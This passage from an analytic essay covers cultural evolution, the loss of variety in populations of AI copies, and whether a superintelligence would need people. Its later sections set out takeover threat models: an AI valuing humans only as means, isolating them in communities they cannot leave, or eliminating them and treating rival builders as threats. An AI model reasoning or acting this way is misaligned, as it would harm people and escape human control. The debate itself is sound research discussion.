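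Henrich estimated that about 800 Tasmanians were learning a given craft from one another at the time of European contact. That is enough to maintain simple skills but, on his account, too few to maintain the hardest ones. He doubted that the cold climate explained the loss of those skills, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar climate and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing.

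Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They say bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians still made baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which were harder. If so, they lost a simpler skill than some they kept, the opposite of what the model predicts. Henrich, however, describes the same people's boats as crude rafts, so part of the dispute is about the evidence.

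Vaesen and colleagues also object that the result depends on everyone copying the best person. In simulations where learners copied their parents or the majority, population size had no effect on skill, and field studies suggest that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection by considering learners who copy the best person only some of the time and otherwise copy a parent. Change is then slower, but the critical population stays the same. So the model works only if at least some people seek out the most skilled.

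Most tests on other societies do not support the theory. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortages. Only two supported the theory, and both concerned people who produced their own food. One of them, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found richer and more complex toolkits in larger populations across 40 farming and herding groups. Among hunter-gatherers, risk predicts toolkits better than population density does, according to *Expanding the causal menu*. The result also depends on how complexity is defined. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found a much smaller role for population size when they used the economist Herbert Simon's definition,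 which concerns how far the parts of a thing depend on one another.

The evidence that population size alone explains prehistoric technology is therefore weak. The objection that people don't always copy the best has less force for AI, because developers can make agents do so. FunSearch did this, which was possible only because every program had a score.

### Why partly connected groups found more

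Contact lets people combine ideas, but too much contact can leave them with no different ideas to combine. Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, using a computer game in which players mix ingredients to make a remedy for a virus.

Players started with six ingredients and combined three at a time. One of the 56 possible mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another unlocked B1. Mixtures that used A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and the B line worked the same way. To get further, a player needed both A3 and B3. A player who was doing well with the A line had little reason to start on the B line, since early B mixtures scored worse.

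The 144 participants, all students according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, played 72 rounds in groups of six. In fully connected groups, each player saw the remedies of all five others after every round. The other groups were split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's remedies until round 36, after which individuals occasionally visited another pair.

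| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Three pairs with visits |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

The last row represents none of the 12 fully connected groups and seven of the 12 separated groups, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1 percent of the time. All seven went on to combine the two lines. Fully connected groups did better early on, but players quickly copied whoever was ahead, and these groups found their best remedy after only 35 rounds on average. Some separated groups also failed, three of them because all their pairs happened to follow the same line, so the visitors had nothing new to offer.

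In this game, copying an ingredient was effortless. Derex and Boyd note that small isolated groups outside the laboratory lose skills more easily, as in Henrich's model, so they expect some intermediate amount of contact to be best. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) likewise concluded that an intermediate level of population fragmentation is best. The result also depends on the kind of problem. In an earlier experiment, where players searched a map for the best spot and could jump anywhere at any time, well-connected groups did better.

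*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people and AI creating together, cites a study of four centuries of professional Go openings that fits the idea of an intermediate optimum. Openings were most varied when the number of players was neither very small nor very large, and variety peaked in the early 1980s. It then fell as many small circles of players merged into a few large ones, decades before AlphaGo. Superhuman programs caused only a modest, short-lived disruption, so researchers who want to attribute the similarity of openings to AI first have to separate its effect from that of better-connected players.

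### What similarity costs a population of copies

Henrich's formula gives a rough idea of how much variety a population of AI copies loses. This arithmetic is illustrative. Assume that each copy's error has a shared part, which averages zero over time, and an individual part, which follows the Gumbel curve. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation r, only the individual part can make one copy better than the others, and its spread is β√(1 − r). The table keeps α/β at 8.

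| Error correlation | Useful spread | Critical population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,700 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 46,000 |
| 0.65 | 59% | 420,000 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 54 billion |

Kim and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.65 between different models that rated résumés, so mixing today's models might avoid most, but not all, of the loss in the last row.

Adding more copies can therefore make up for their similarity in a search for the best idea, because each extra copy is another chance at a rare lucky result. But it takes a very large number of copies, and someone or something has to find the best result among them. If checking a result took one second, a single computer would need about 1,700 years to check 54 billion. In averaging, more copies can't make up for similarity, because the error they share remains however many there are.

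Unlike Henrich's net-makers, AI systems can store their best version exactly, so a small population does not lose skill and there is no critical size. Similarity still slows improvement. If a typical change leaves a program neither better nor worse (α is zero), a population with a correlation of 0.9 would need about 11 billion copies to improve as fast as 1,000 independent searchers. It would need about 10²⁴ copies if the results followed a bell curve, which has fewer extreme values than the Gumbel curve.

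### Models that rewrite one another's texts

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied how texts change as language models pass them along, as messages do in the children's game. They gave a model a human-written text, passed its output to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeated this 50 times. They tested six models on 20 starting texts, asking them to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They didn't retrain the models, so any drift came from the rewriting alone.

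The researchers measured each text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. To see whether different texts drifted towards the same point, called an attractor, they fitted a line that predicts a text's final score from its starting score. For example, if the final score is 40 plus a fifth of the starting score, texts that start at 0 and 100 end at 40 and 60, and another 50 steps would bring them to 48 and 52. The attractor is 50, and its strength is 0.8 because each 50-step run removes four fifths of a text's distance from it.

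Variety mostly fell. Toxicity quickly dropped to nearly zero whatever the starting text, while positivity stayed fairly varied when the models only had to rephrase. Attraction was strongest when the models had the most freedom, as in continuing a text, so open-ended tasks may not keep AI populations varied. However, the four measured properties capture little of a text's ideas, since two stories can be equally long and cheerful but have nothing else in common.

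Different models had different attractors. For example, texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with Mixtral. Separate chains of different models could therefore preserve some variety that a single chain would lose.

### What people add to mixed groups

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, in which people and AI agents rewrote stories in a network. Each network was a five-by-five grid and ran for 25 rounds. In each round, the person or AI at each position chose a neighbour's story from the previous round and elaborated on it. Every network began with the same story, about a man named John who thinks he has lost his key until he hears his cat playing with it behind the door. One network consisted of people, one of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one of both, with people writing 254 of its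 625 contributions.

The researchers measured variety by how different the words of the stories were.

| Network | Average creativity rating (1 to 5) | Average variety | Change in variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | 0.823 | not reported as a gain |
| GPT-4o only | 3.57 | 0.880 | −0.034 |
| Mixed | 2.33 | 0.860 | +0.098 |

The AI network began with the most varied stories, but they drifted towards themes such as dreams and outer space. The mixed network started out about as varied as the human one and ended as the most varied of the three. Shiiku and colleagues attribute this to the combination of GPT-4o, which discarded much of each story and invented new material, and people, who kept John, the cat and the key.

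The mixed network gained in variety, but its stories didn't get better ratings than those of people alone. Judging by the numbers, there also seems to have been only one network of each kind. Stories in a network depend on earlier ones, so a chance event early on could have affected everything after it.

Youngblood and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues in which people and models searched together for good solutions. Without people, the models settled on a single strategy in 99 percent of rounds, while people explored more widely. Mixed groups did better than groups of either kind and kept more variety than groups of models. In the story network, by contrast, people were more conservative than the models, so the benefit of mixing may come from the difference between people and models rather than from any one thing that people always supply.

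People may also contribute more through what they ask for than through how they judge the results. In chains where people and models took turns improving code, AI raters gave inflated scores and preferred their own work. But according to the same review, letting an AI choose which version to keep did not make the results worse as long as a person still wrote the instructions. The experiment covered only one kind of task, so it isn't strong evidence that human judgment is unnecessary for others.

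New ideas can also travel from machines to people. In a 2026 study by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, the first generation of a problem-solving experiment included three agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents had a counterintuitive strategy that only 1 in 600 people discovered alone. People learned it from them, and it persisted through four later generations of only people. A small minority of machines added variety that the human population would probably not have produced by itself.

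### Machines as part of culture

Brinkmann and colleagues set out a framework for such effects in their 2023 article *Machine Culture*. They argue that machines now take part in all three processes that cultural evolution requires: producing new variants, selecting among them and passing them on. A program can invent a Go move, a recommendation system can influence which songs people hear, and a chatbot can teach someone a technique it learned from others.

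Algorithms and chatbots change who learns from whom. People tend to adopt views that seem common, and Youngblood and colleagues point out that an algorithm can make an unusual opinion look like the majority's by showing it to someone repeatedly. A chatbot that millions of people consult also brings them closer to a fully connected group, because they all learn from the same source.

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are better understood as cultural and social technologies than as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print and markets, which also let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, a million copies of a model are more like a million copies of the same library than a million minds, and the human population is still the one that matters for innovation.

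The comparison to a library explains well why copies of a model tend to have the same ideas, but it is less useful for explaining the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026, because a library doesn't produce new proofs. Defenders of the view could reply that people posed the problems and wrote the mathematics the proofs relied on. Both claims can be true, so the disagreement is partly about how much credit a tool deserves for recombining what people supplied.

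### Building variety into AI populations

Developers could try to make AI populations varied on purpose, and researchers have tested several ways of doing this.

Adding randomness is the simplest way to increase variety, but the telephone experiments give little support for it. When Perez and colleagues raised the temperature of a small Llama model, which makes its word choices more random, texts in the more constrained tasks were drawn more strongly to an attractor. Small, well-placed amounts of randomness can help in other settings. Youngblood and colleagues cite an experiment in which each person in a network had to choose a colour different from their neighbours'. Simple bots that occasionally chose at random helped the group out of dead ends if they were at the centre of the network, but not if they chose at random more often or were at the edge.

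Another approach is to give each copy of a model a different character or prompt. Invented personalities made the pictures in the Picbreeder experiment more varied, but part of the added variety was noise. Youngblood and colleagues report that suggesting ideas from an unrelated field reliably makes people more original but does not change models' output. Methods that work on people therefore need separate testing on models.

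Developers can also combine models from different companies. The review reports partial benefits from putting GPT and Claude in the same story network, even though each was limited on its own. This fits the arithmetic above, in which lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.65 makes a large difference but still leaves a large loss.

Limiting contact between groups has the most support from experiments with people, and some AI systems already do it. FunSearch kept separate populations of programs and shared good programs between them only every few hours, much as Derex and Boyd's players visited other pairs only occasionally. But separation only helps if the groups develop in different directions. Separate copies of one model may all take the same path, as the pairs did in the three groups of students where they had nothing to exchange.

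Giving AI systems different experience might address that problem more directly. One system could work with a chemistry laboratory and another with a shipping company, and each would learn contingent facts the other lacked. Their differences would fade if they trained on each other's output, as in the networks Wei and colleagues studied.

Nobody has established which of these methods works best, or what mix of people and machines to use. Youngblood and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence comes from individuals or pairs using a single tool, and they call for experiments with many people and many models over many rounds. These experiments would have to run long enough to show the benefits of variety, which can take time to appear. For example, a developer who had compared Derex and Boyd's two arrangements before the pairs made contact would probably have chosen the fully connected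 groups.

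## Whether a superintelligence would need human input

No superintelligence exists, so nobody can measure what human input would add to one. Research on today's systems still helps, but the answer depends on whether "need" means that a superintelligence would stop making progress without human input, that it would do better with it, or that the benefit would justify the resources it takes.

The claim that a superintelligence would stall without human input is the hardest to defend. Models trained repeatedly on their own outputs need some real data to stay stable, but archives, telescopes and laboratories can all supply it. AlphaGo Zero made discoveries in Go, where the rules are fixed, without training on any human games. A superintelligence would need living people only for facts that originate with them, such as what they want, and only if its goals involved those facts.

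It is harder to rule out that people would improve a superintelligence's results at least slightly. By the weighting formula, even a much weaker judge helps if its errors are independent enough of the AI's. If the AI's errors were a thousandth as large as a person's, input from a person with independent errors would still cut the AI's error variance by about one millionth. But the AI would need roughly 4 million past questions with known answers to confirm that the correlation between their errors was low enough for the person's input to help.

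Whether people would be worth the resources they use depends on the AI's goals and on what else could give it the same help. Most of the dispute is about these two factors.

### Acts that nobody can rerun

In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working part-time on AI safety at OpenAI, said he never wanted to frame an AI's picture or poem, however good, because he could get a thousand others like it by refreshing the page. Anyone can rewind a model and run it again, so in his view it never commits to a work. A novelist who spends ten years on one book gives up the other books she could have written in that time.

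Aaronson's larger example is the Beatles. An AI trained on their songs might write 5,000 more in the style of "Yesterday". But by about 1967 the Beatles were aiming at something no musician had quite aimed at before, and their listeners came to judge music by the new standard. Aaronson asks why people would follow an AI in a new direction when they can see a thousand other directions it could have taken. If a person chooses the direction, that person has arguably made the important decision.

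Aaronson admits that this is unfair to AI, since people could agree not to look at the alternatives. A developer could also run a model once and delete it, which would make its work as unrepeatable as a novelist's. Whether anyone would then value the work depends on human taste. The argument therefore supports a lasting role for people where the audience is human, but a superintelligence designing a power station would have no reason to prefer a design that nobody could generate again.

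People might one day be copyable too. Aaronson answers with the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which rules out a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If the firing of neurons captures everything that matters about a person, the theorem is irrelevant, because that firing is ordinary information and can be copied. If a copy has to be accurate down to the molecules, nobody can make one. In that case, no machine could give reliable probabilities for a person's choices far into the future without taking measurements that would change the person.

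Unpredictability alone doesn't make something worth observing, as the noisy television example showed. An AI learns nothing useful when a stray particle tips somebody's choice from tea to coffee. One reader of the talk objected that bacteria and quantum computers would also count as special. Aaronson replied that his best candidate for what has value is intelligent behaviour closely mixed with physical unclonability. In a comment on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, said it was odd to link human specialness to unpredictability.

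Aaronson proposes training AIs to protect minds that nobody can copy or back up, and to defer to their wishes where possible, at least until researchers have another way to make AI safe. He isn't sure that this would help, and he says that human specialness is no defence against an AI that doesn't care about it. He is proposing values for developers to give an AI, not predicting that an AI without those values would need people.

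### Whether a curious AI would keep people

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has a theory that a maximally curious and truthful AI would probably be the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. He said that wiping people out would free only enough resources for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose the information it could have gained by watching. He called this a matter of probability, not certainty.

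Patel agreed that people are more interesting than rocks but suggested that an AI could turn the same matter into something even more interesting. Musk answered that understanding requires variety as well as quantity, and that many copies of one robot add little variety. This is a good reply to a plan for identical robots, but it doesn't work against an AI that builds a million different kinds, a possibility Patel also raised.

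Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, reject the argument more completely. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to the book, they say that a superintelligence probably wouldn't value fascination at all. They argue that an AI could investigate the world without feeling curious, just as chess programs win without feeling determined.

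Another supplement, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, discusses an odd patch of dirt that might hide treasure. A curious person digs because she wants to know what is there, but a mind without curiosity could also see that such digging is sometimes worthwhile. If one odd patch in 100 hides a coin worth 500 euros and digging costs 2 euros, the average gain is 3 euros per patch. The AI would dig only where it expected a gain, so it might have no interest in how humanity turns out unless the answer served some other goal.

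Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that valued interesting things would probably have better uses for the matter and energy that people use. They add that if it found people the most fascinating thing possible, the result would likely be horrible. For example, an AI that wanted to understand grief could learn more by causing it than by waiting for it to happen.

Musk's argument is strongest as a claim that living cultures produce contingent facts. Nobody in 1950 could have worked out from the records available then which songs, slang and religions people would have today. Storms on Jupiter are also hard to predict, but knowing a society's past helps an observer understand what it does next. Human history therefore fits what Hughes and colleagues mean by open-ended better than weather does, because it is both new and learnable. Human society may be the richest known source of that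 kind of novelty. However, a superintelligence could also create societies of AIs, and nobody knows whether their histories would be richer or poorer than ours.

### Errors that a mind cannot find in itself

However few mistakes a superintelligence made, it would be sure that some of its beliefs were wrong but unable to say which. An author can be in the same position with her book, believing each sentence but sure that some are wrong, because she would have corrected any errors she could identify. If the superintelligence rechecked its work by the same methods, it would tend to repeat the same mistakes, just as the Go program KataGo did not discover its weakness with rings of stones by playing against itself.

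An AI could try to solve this by building critics that differ from it, as developers already do when they build variety into AI populations. But it would have to decide how the critics should differ. It might vary their training data, structure and goals, yet still share an assumption with all of them that it never thought to question. People differ from the AI in ways it didn't have to think of, because those differences come from evolution and thousands of years of separate history.

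People also would not have to be right often. If the AI could check an objection with little compute, it could read a million bad ones to find one that exposed an important mistake. As with the yes-or-no judges discussed earlier, a person's answer could be worth checking even if the AI should not rely on it.

The main weakness of the argument for human input is that an AI trained on human writing may have inherited human blind spots, which people are bad at spotting. The AI could also get corrections it would not have thought of from sources other than people. A bridge collapse, for example, can reveal a false assumption about steel that nobody had thought to question. The AI could also evolve critics from random starting points and let them learn in different environments, so that it would not have chosen most of the differences among them.

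People would have the most to offer a superintelligence on questions that no experiment can settle, where their views come from a way of living that the AI has never shared. Many moral questions are like this, but the AI would need a reason to care about the answers.

### Better means to the same ends

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could solve almost any problem more efficiently without keeping people alive, well and free. They cite chess, where a person teamed with a program now plays worse than the program alone, and medicine, where doctors who use AI often do worse than the AI alone.

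These examples fit the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, in which adding a person to an AI that was better at the task lowered performance. But the people in those experiments could usually overrule the AI. A superintelligence could ask people for advice and ignore it when it was bad, losing only the time and resources it spent asking. So the examples are better evidence that people shouldn't have the final say on a chess move than that their advice has no value.

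The stronger part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument compares people with the alternatives a superintelligence would have. They grant, for the sake of argument, that diverse perspectives would help it, but reply that it could design AI minds that would be far more diverse than people and use much less energy. Even if people could catch some of its errors, the AI would keep people for that purpose only if they caught more mistakes than the best other critics it could run on the same resources.

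The energy claim concerns future designs. A human body uses about 100 watts, less than a single leading AI chip. But the world uses about 2,500 watts per person when homes, transport and industry are counted, and one chip can serve many users at once. A superintelligence could plausibly build minds that run on less energy than people do. The claim about diversity is less certain, since today's models from competing companies share many of their errors. But Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about what a superintelligence could build, and nobody has shown that AI systems will always be this similar.

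They also think people reason backwards on this subject, starting with a pleasant outcome, such as a future in which AIs keep people around, and then looking for a reason why an AI would want it. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't refute any particular reason. The argument about blind spots, for example, would be equally good if nobody liked its conclusion.

### How well simulated people replace real ones

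An AI that did want human input might not need living humans. It could record everyone once, then ask simulated versions of them any question. Researchers have already built crude simulations of this kind.

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 language model on 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. One kind of experiment asks people to choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers tested the model on people whose choices it hadn't been trained on. It typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 56 percent for the original Llama and 57 percent for specialised psychological models.

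In a version with three slot machines, Centaur also predicted choices better than both, although it had not been trained on any experiment with exactly three. In one game, some people repeat whatever choice was just rewarded, some plan ahead and some do a mixture of the two. When Centaur played the game by itself, its simulated players varied in the same way.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur appears to predict some participants' decisions, but raises theoretical concerns about treating it as a theory of the mind. A model that imitates choices without working as people do could fail in situations unlike those it trained on, which is where an AI would most want to know what people think.

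Predicting a particular person is a harder test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and told it to respond as that person. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and these digital twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article. The correlation between people and their twins averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for twins given only the person's demographics.

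The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were also closer to the answers the same model gave when it had no information about anyone than to those of the person it was imitating. Peng and colleagues calculate that even the twins' average answers were only about as accurate as the average from a random sample of ten people. Switching to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem, and using Centaur as the base model made the results worse.

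Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study they later updated with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers removed from the simulations' input any question the simulations would have to answer.

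| Basis for predicting a person's answer | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The same person's answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is relative to how accurately people reproduce their own answers, and that it covers questionnaires and tasks, not long-term likeness. By the same measure, the best simulation in the table scores 92 percent, but always giving the most common answer would score 75 percent. A more informative measure is the simulation's improvement over that baseline, which is about two thirds of the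 way to the person's own consistency.

The interviews did not help predict what people did in five economic games with real payments, where the simulations were no more accurate than guessing the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that people describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act when incentives change.

Simulations still lose some of the variety in a population. The standard deviation of the simulated survey answers was 70 percent of the human one when the simulations used only demographics, and 87 percent when they used interviews and surveys. If opinions on some issue followed a bell curve, this would reduce the share of people with extreme views by much more than it reduces the overall spread. About 1 person in 740 would hold a view more than three human standard deviations above the average. Only about 1 simulated person in 3,500 would at 87 percent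 of the human spread, and about 1 in 110,000 at 70 percent.

Simulations are better at estimating group averages. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual training records. When two groups of Europeans differed in their answers, the system predicted the direction of the difference correctly 84 percent of the time, where predicting no difference would score 50 percent. On new questions, about 5 percent of its simulated respondents would have had to answer differently to match the real distribution, compared with about 3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which saw only a few examples.

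These results are weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would simulate people better than any 2026 model. But more capable models don't automatically keep more variety. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, narrowed the spread of answers very little when given only demographics, unlike Claude Opus 5.5.

Some of the shortfall may also come from missing information that no amount of intelligence could supply. When the researchers deleted 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so more conversation of the same kind improves accuracy little. A full recording of the brain might improve it much more, unless Aaronson's second possibility is correct.

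A recording also becomes less accurate over time. If 2 percent of people's opinions changed each year in ways that no simulation predicted, a third of the simulated opinions would be out of date after 20 years. The AI could tell the simulated people the news, but their reactions would still be predictions, and it would have to ask living people to check them.

A simulation of people accurate enough to replace them completely might have experiences of its own. An AI that kept such simulations running would arguably still depend on people, in another physical form. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a similar case, in which an AI occasionally runs copies of humans in a controlled setting, and they don't consider it a good outcome.

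### An AI that serves people and an AI with other aims

An AI whose goal is to serve people needs input from them, because it can't tell whether it is succeeding without observing them. Good simulations would let it ask less often. If a town had to decide what to do with its empty school, the AI could simulate the residents' reactions to fifty plans and ask them about only the three that did best. It would still need a few hundred real answers from time to time to check the simulation.

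People also want to make some decisions themselves, and better prediction doesn't remove the need for this kind of human input. Even a perfect forecast of an election would not replace the vote, because a vote is meant to let citizens decide as well as to find out what they prefer. An AI that acted on the forecast would reach the right result but take the decision away from them.

An AI whose goal did not involve people, such as building the largest possible telescope, would value them only as a means. At first, it would need their labour to run power stations and chip factories, but robots could eventually do that work. After that, people could serve as independent critics, a source of facts that can't be worked out by reasoning alone, or a backup that could restart its machines after a disaster. For each role, it would compare them with machines designed for the purpose.

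Human society could also endanger a superintelligence, because people who had built one might build a competitor. The AI would have to weigh this risk against whatever people contributed.

### Some input and billions of free people

A superintelligence could want some human input without wanting eight billion people who live as they choose. Most of the uses discussed so far need far fewer people. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people would be about as accurate for the whole world as for the town with the empty school, and surveying 10,000 would cut the margin of error to about one percentage point.

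Rare ideas are the best reason to want a large population. In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, only 1 in 600 people found the counterintuitive strategy. At that rate, a group of about 1,800 people would have a 95 percent chance of including someone who finds it. For an idea that occurs to one person in a million, the same chance would require about 3 million people, and for one that occurs to one in a billion, about 3 billion. The AI would also have to recognise the idea among everything else those people thought of.

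The argument from independence doesn't guarantee that people would be free either. If people adopted the AI's ideas, much as they already pick up some of chatbots' vocabulary, they would become worse at catching its mistakes. An AI that valued people only for their independence would therefore have a reason to keep them from hearing its views. It might isolate them in communities that it never contacted and that they weren't free to leave.

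In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the number of horses fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. The remaining horses survive because people like them. If the same happened to humanity, billions of people would die, but the survivors could still supply an AI with human data.

Musk expects people to eventually have less than 1 percent of all intelligence, and he told Patel that he doesn't think they would be in charge. When Patel observed that people don't try to spread chimpanzees, Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but created protected areas for them. The comparison supports the view that humans would survive, but chimpanzees in a reserve have little influence on what happens outside it.

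The best argument for leaving humanity free relies on how little a superintelligence would give up by doing so. Earth receives about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light. Suppose an AI that could use all of the Sun's light thought people might one day help it avoid an error that would lose it 1 percent of everything it had. If it ignored the alternatives and the danger from rivals, leaving people free would be worthwhile if the chance of this were more than about 1 in 20 million. It would not have to manage them or understand in advance how they would help.

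Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the AI should compare keeping people with other uses of Earth's sunlight, not with leaving it unused. Designed critics that were twice as likely to catch the error would be a better use of those resources, however little people needed. Keeping people would also take the largest share of the AI's resources at the start, when it has only Earth's. An AI that cared about people even slightly might still spare them, but *Resources for Chapter 5*, another of the book's supplements, says that an AI is unlikely to care even that much.

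### Where the two sides disagree on facts

The largest disagreement is about what a superintelligence would want. Yudkowsky and Soares think its goals would almost certainly leave no place for human flourishing, although they say in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that their book's title doesn't express complete certainty. Musk and Aaronson think developers may be able to instil curiosity or respect for people. Both proposals depend on training producing the intended values and on those values surviving as the system becomes more capable. Experiments on current models can't establish either for a superintelligence.

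The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* objects that the book barely defends its premise that nobody could soon build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. If the premise is false, developers might build a system that only answers questions honestly. It would have no projects of its own for which people could be useful or not, and people would still supply the questions.

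The two sides also disagree about whether designed minds could be as independent of a superintelligence as people are. Researchers can test a small version of this now by collecting questions that a strong model answers wrongly, then comparing how often people and models designed to differ from it answer them correctly. If those models did as well as people on every kind of question, the argument from blind spots would be much weaker. The argument would be harder to dismiss if people kept catching errors that all the models missed, including models trained on different data for different goals.

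Researchers can also partly test how much of a person a recording can capture. Park and colleagues compared their simulations with answers that people gave two weeks apart. A study that compared simulations built today with the same people's choices in 2036 would show how quickly a recording goes out of date, and whether more detailed recordings stay accurate longer.
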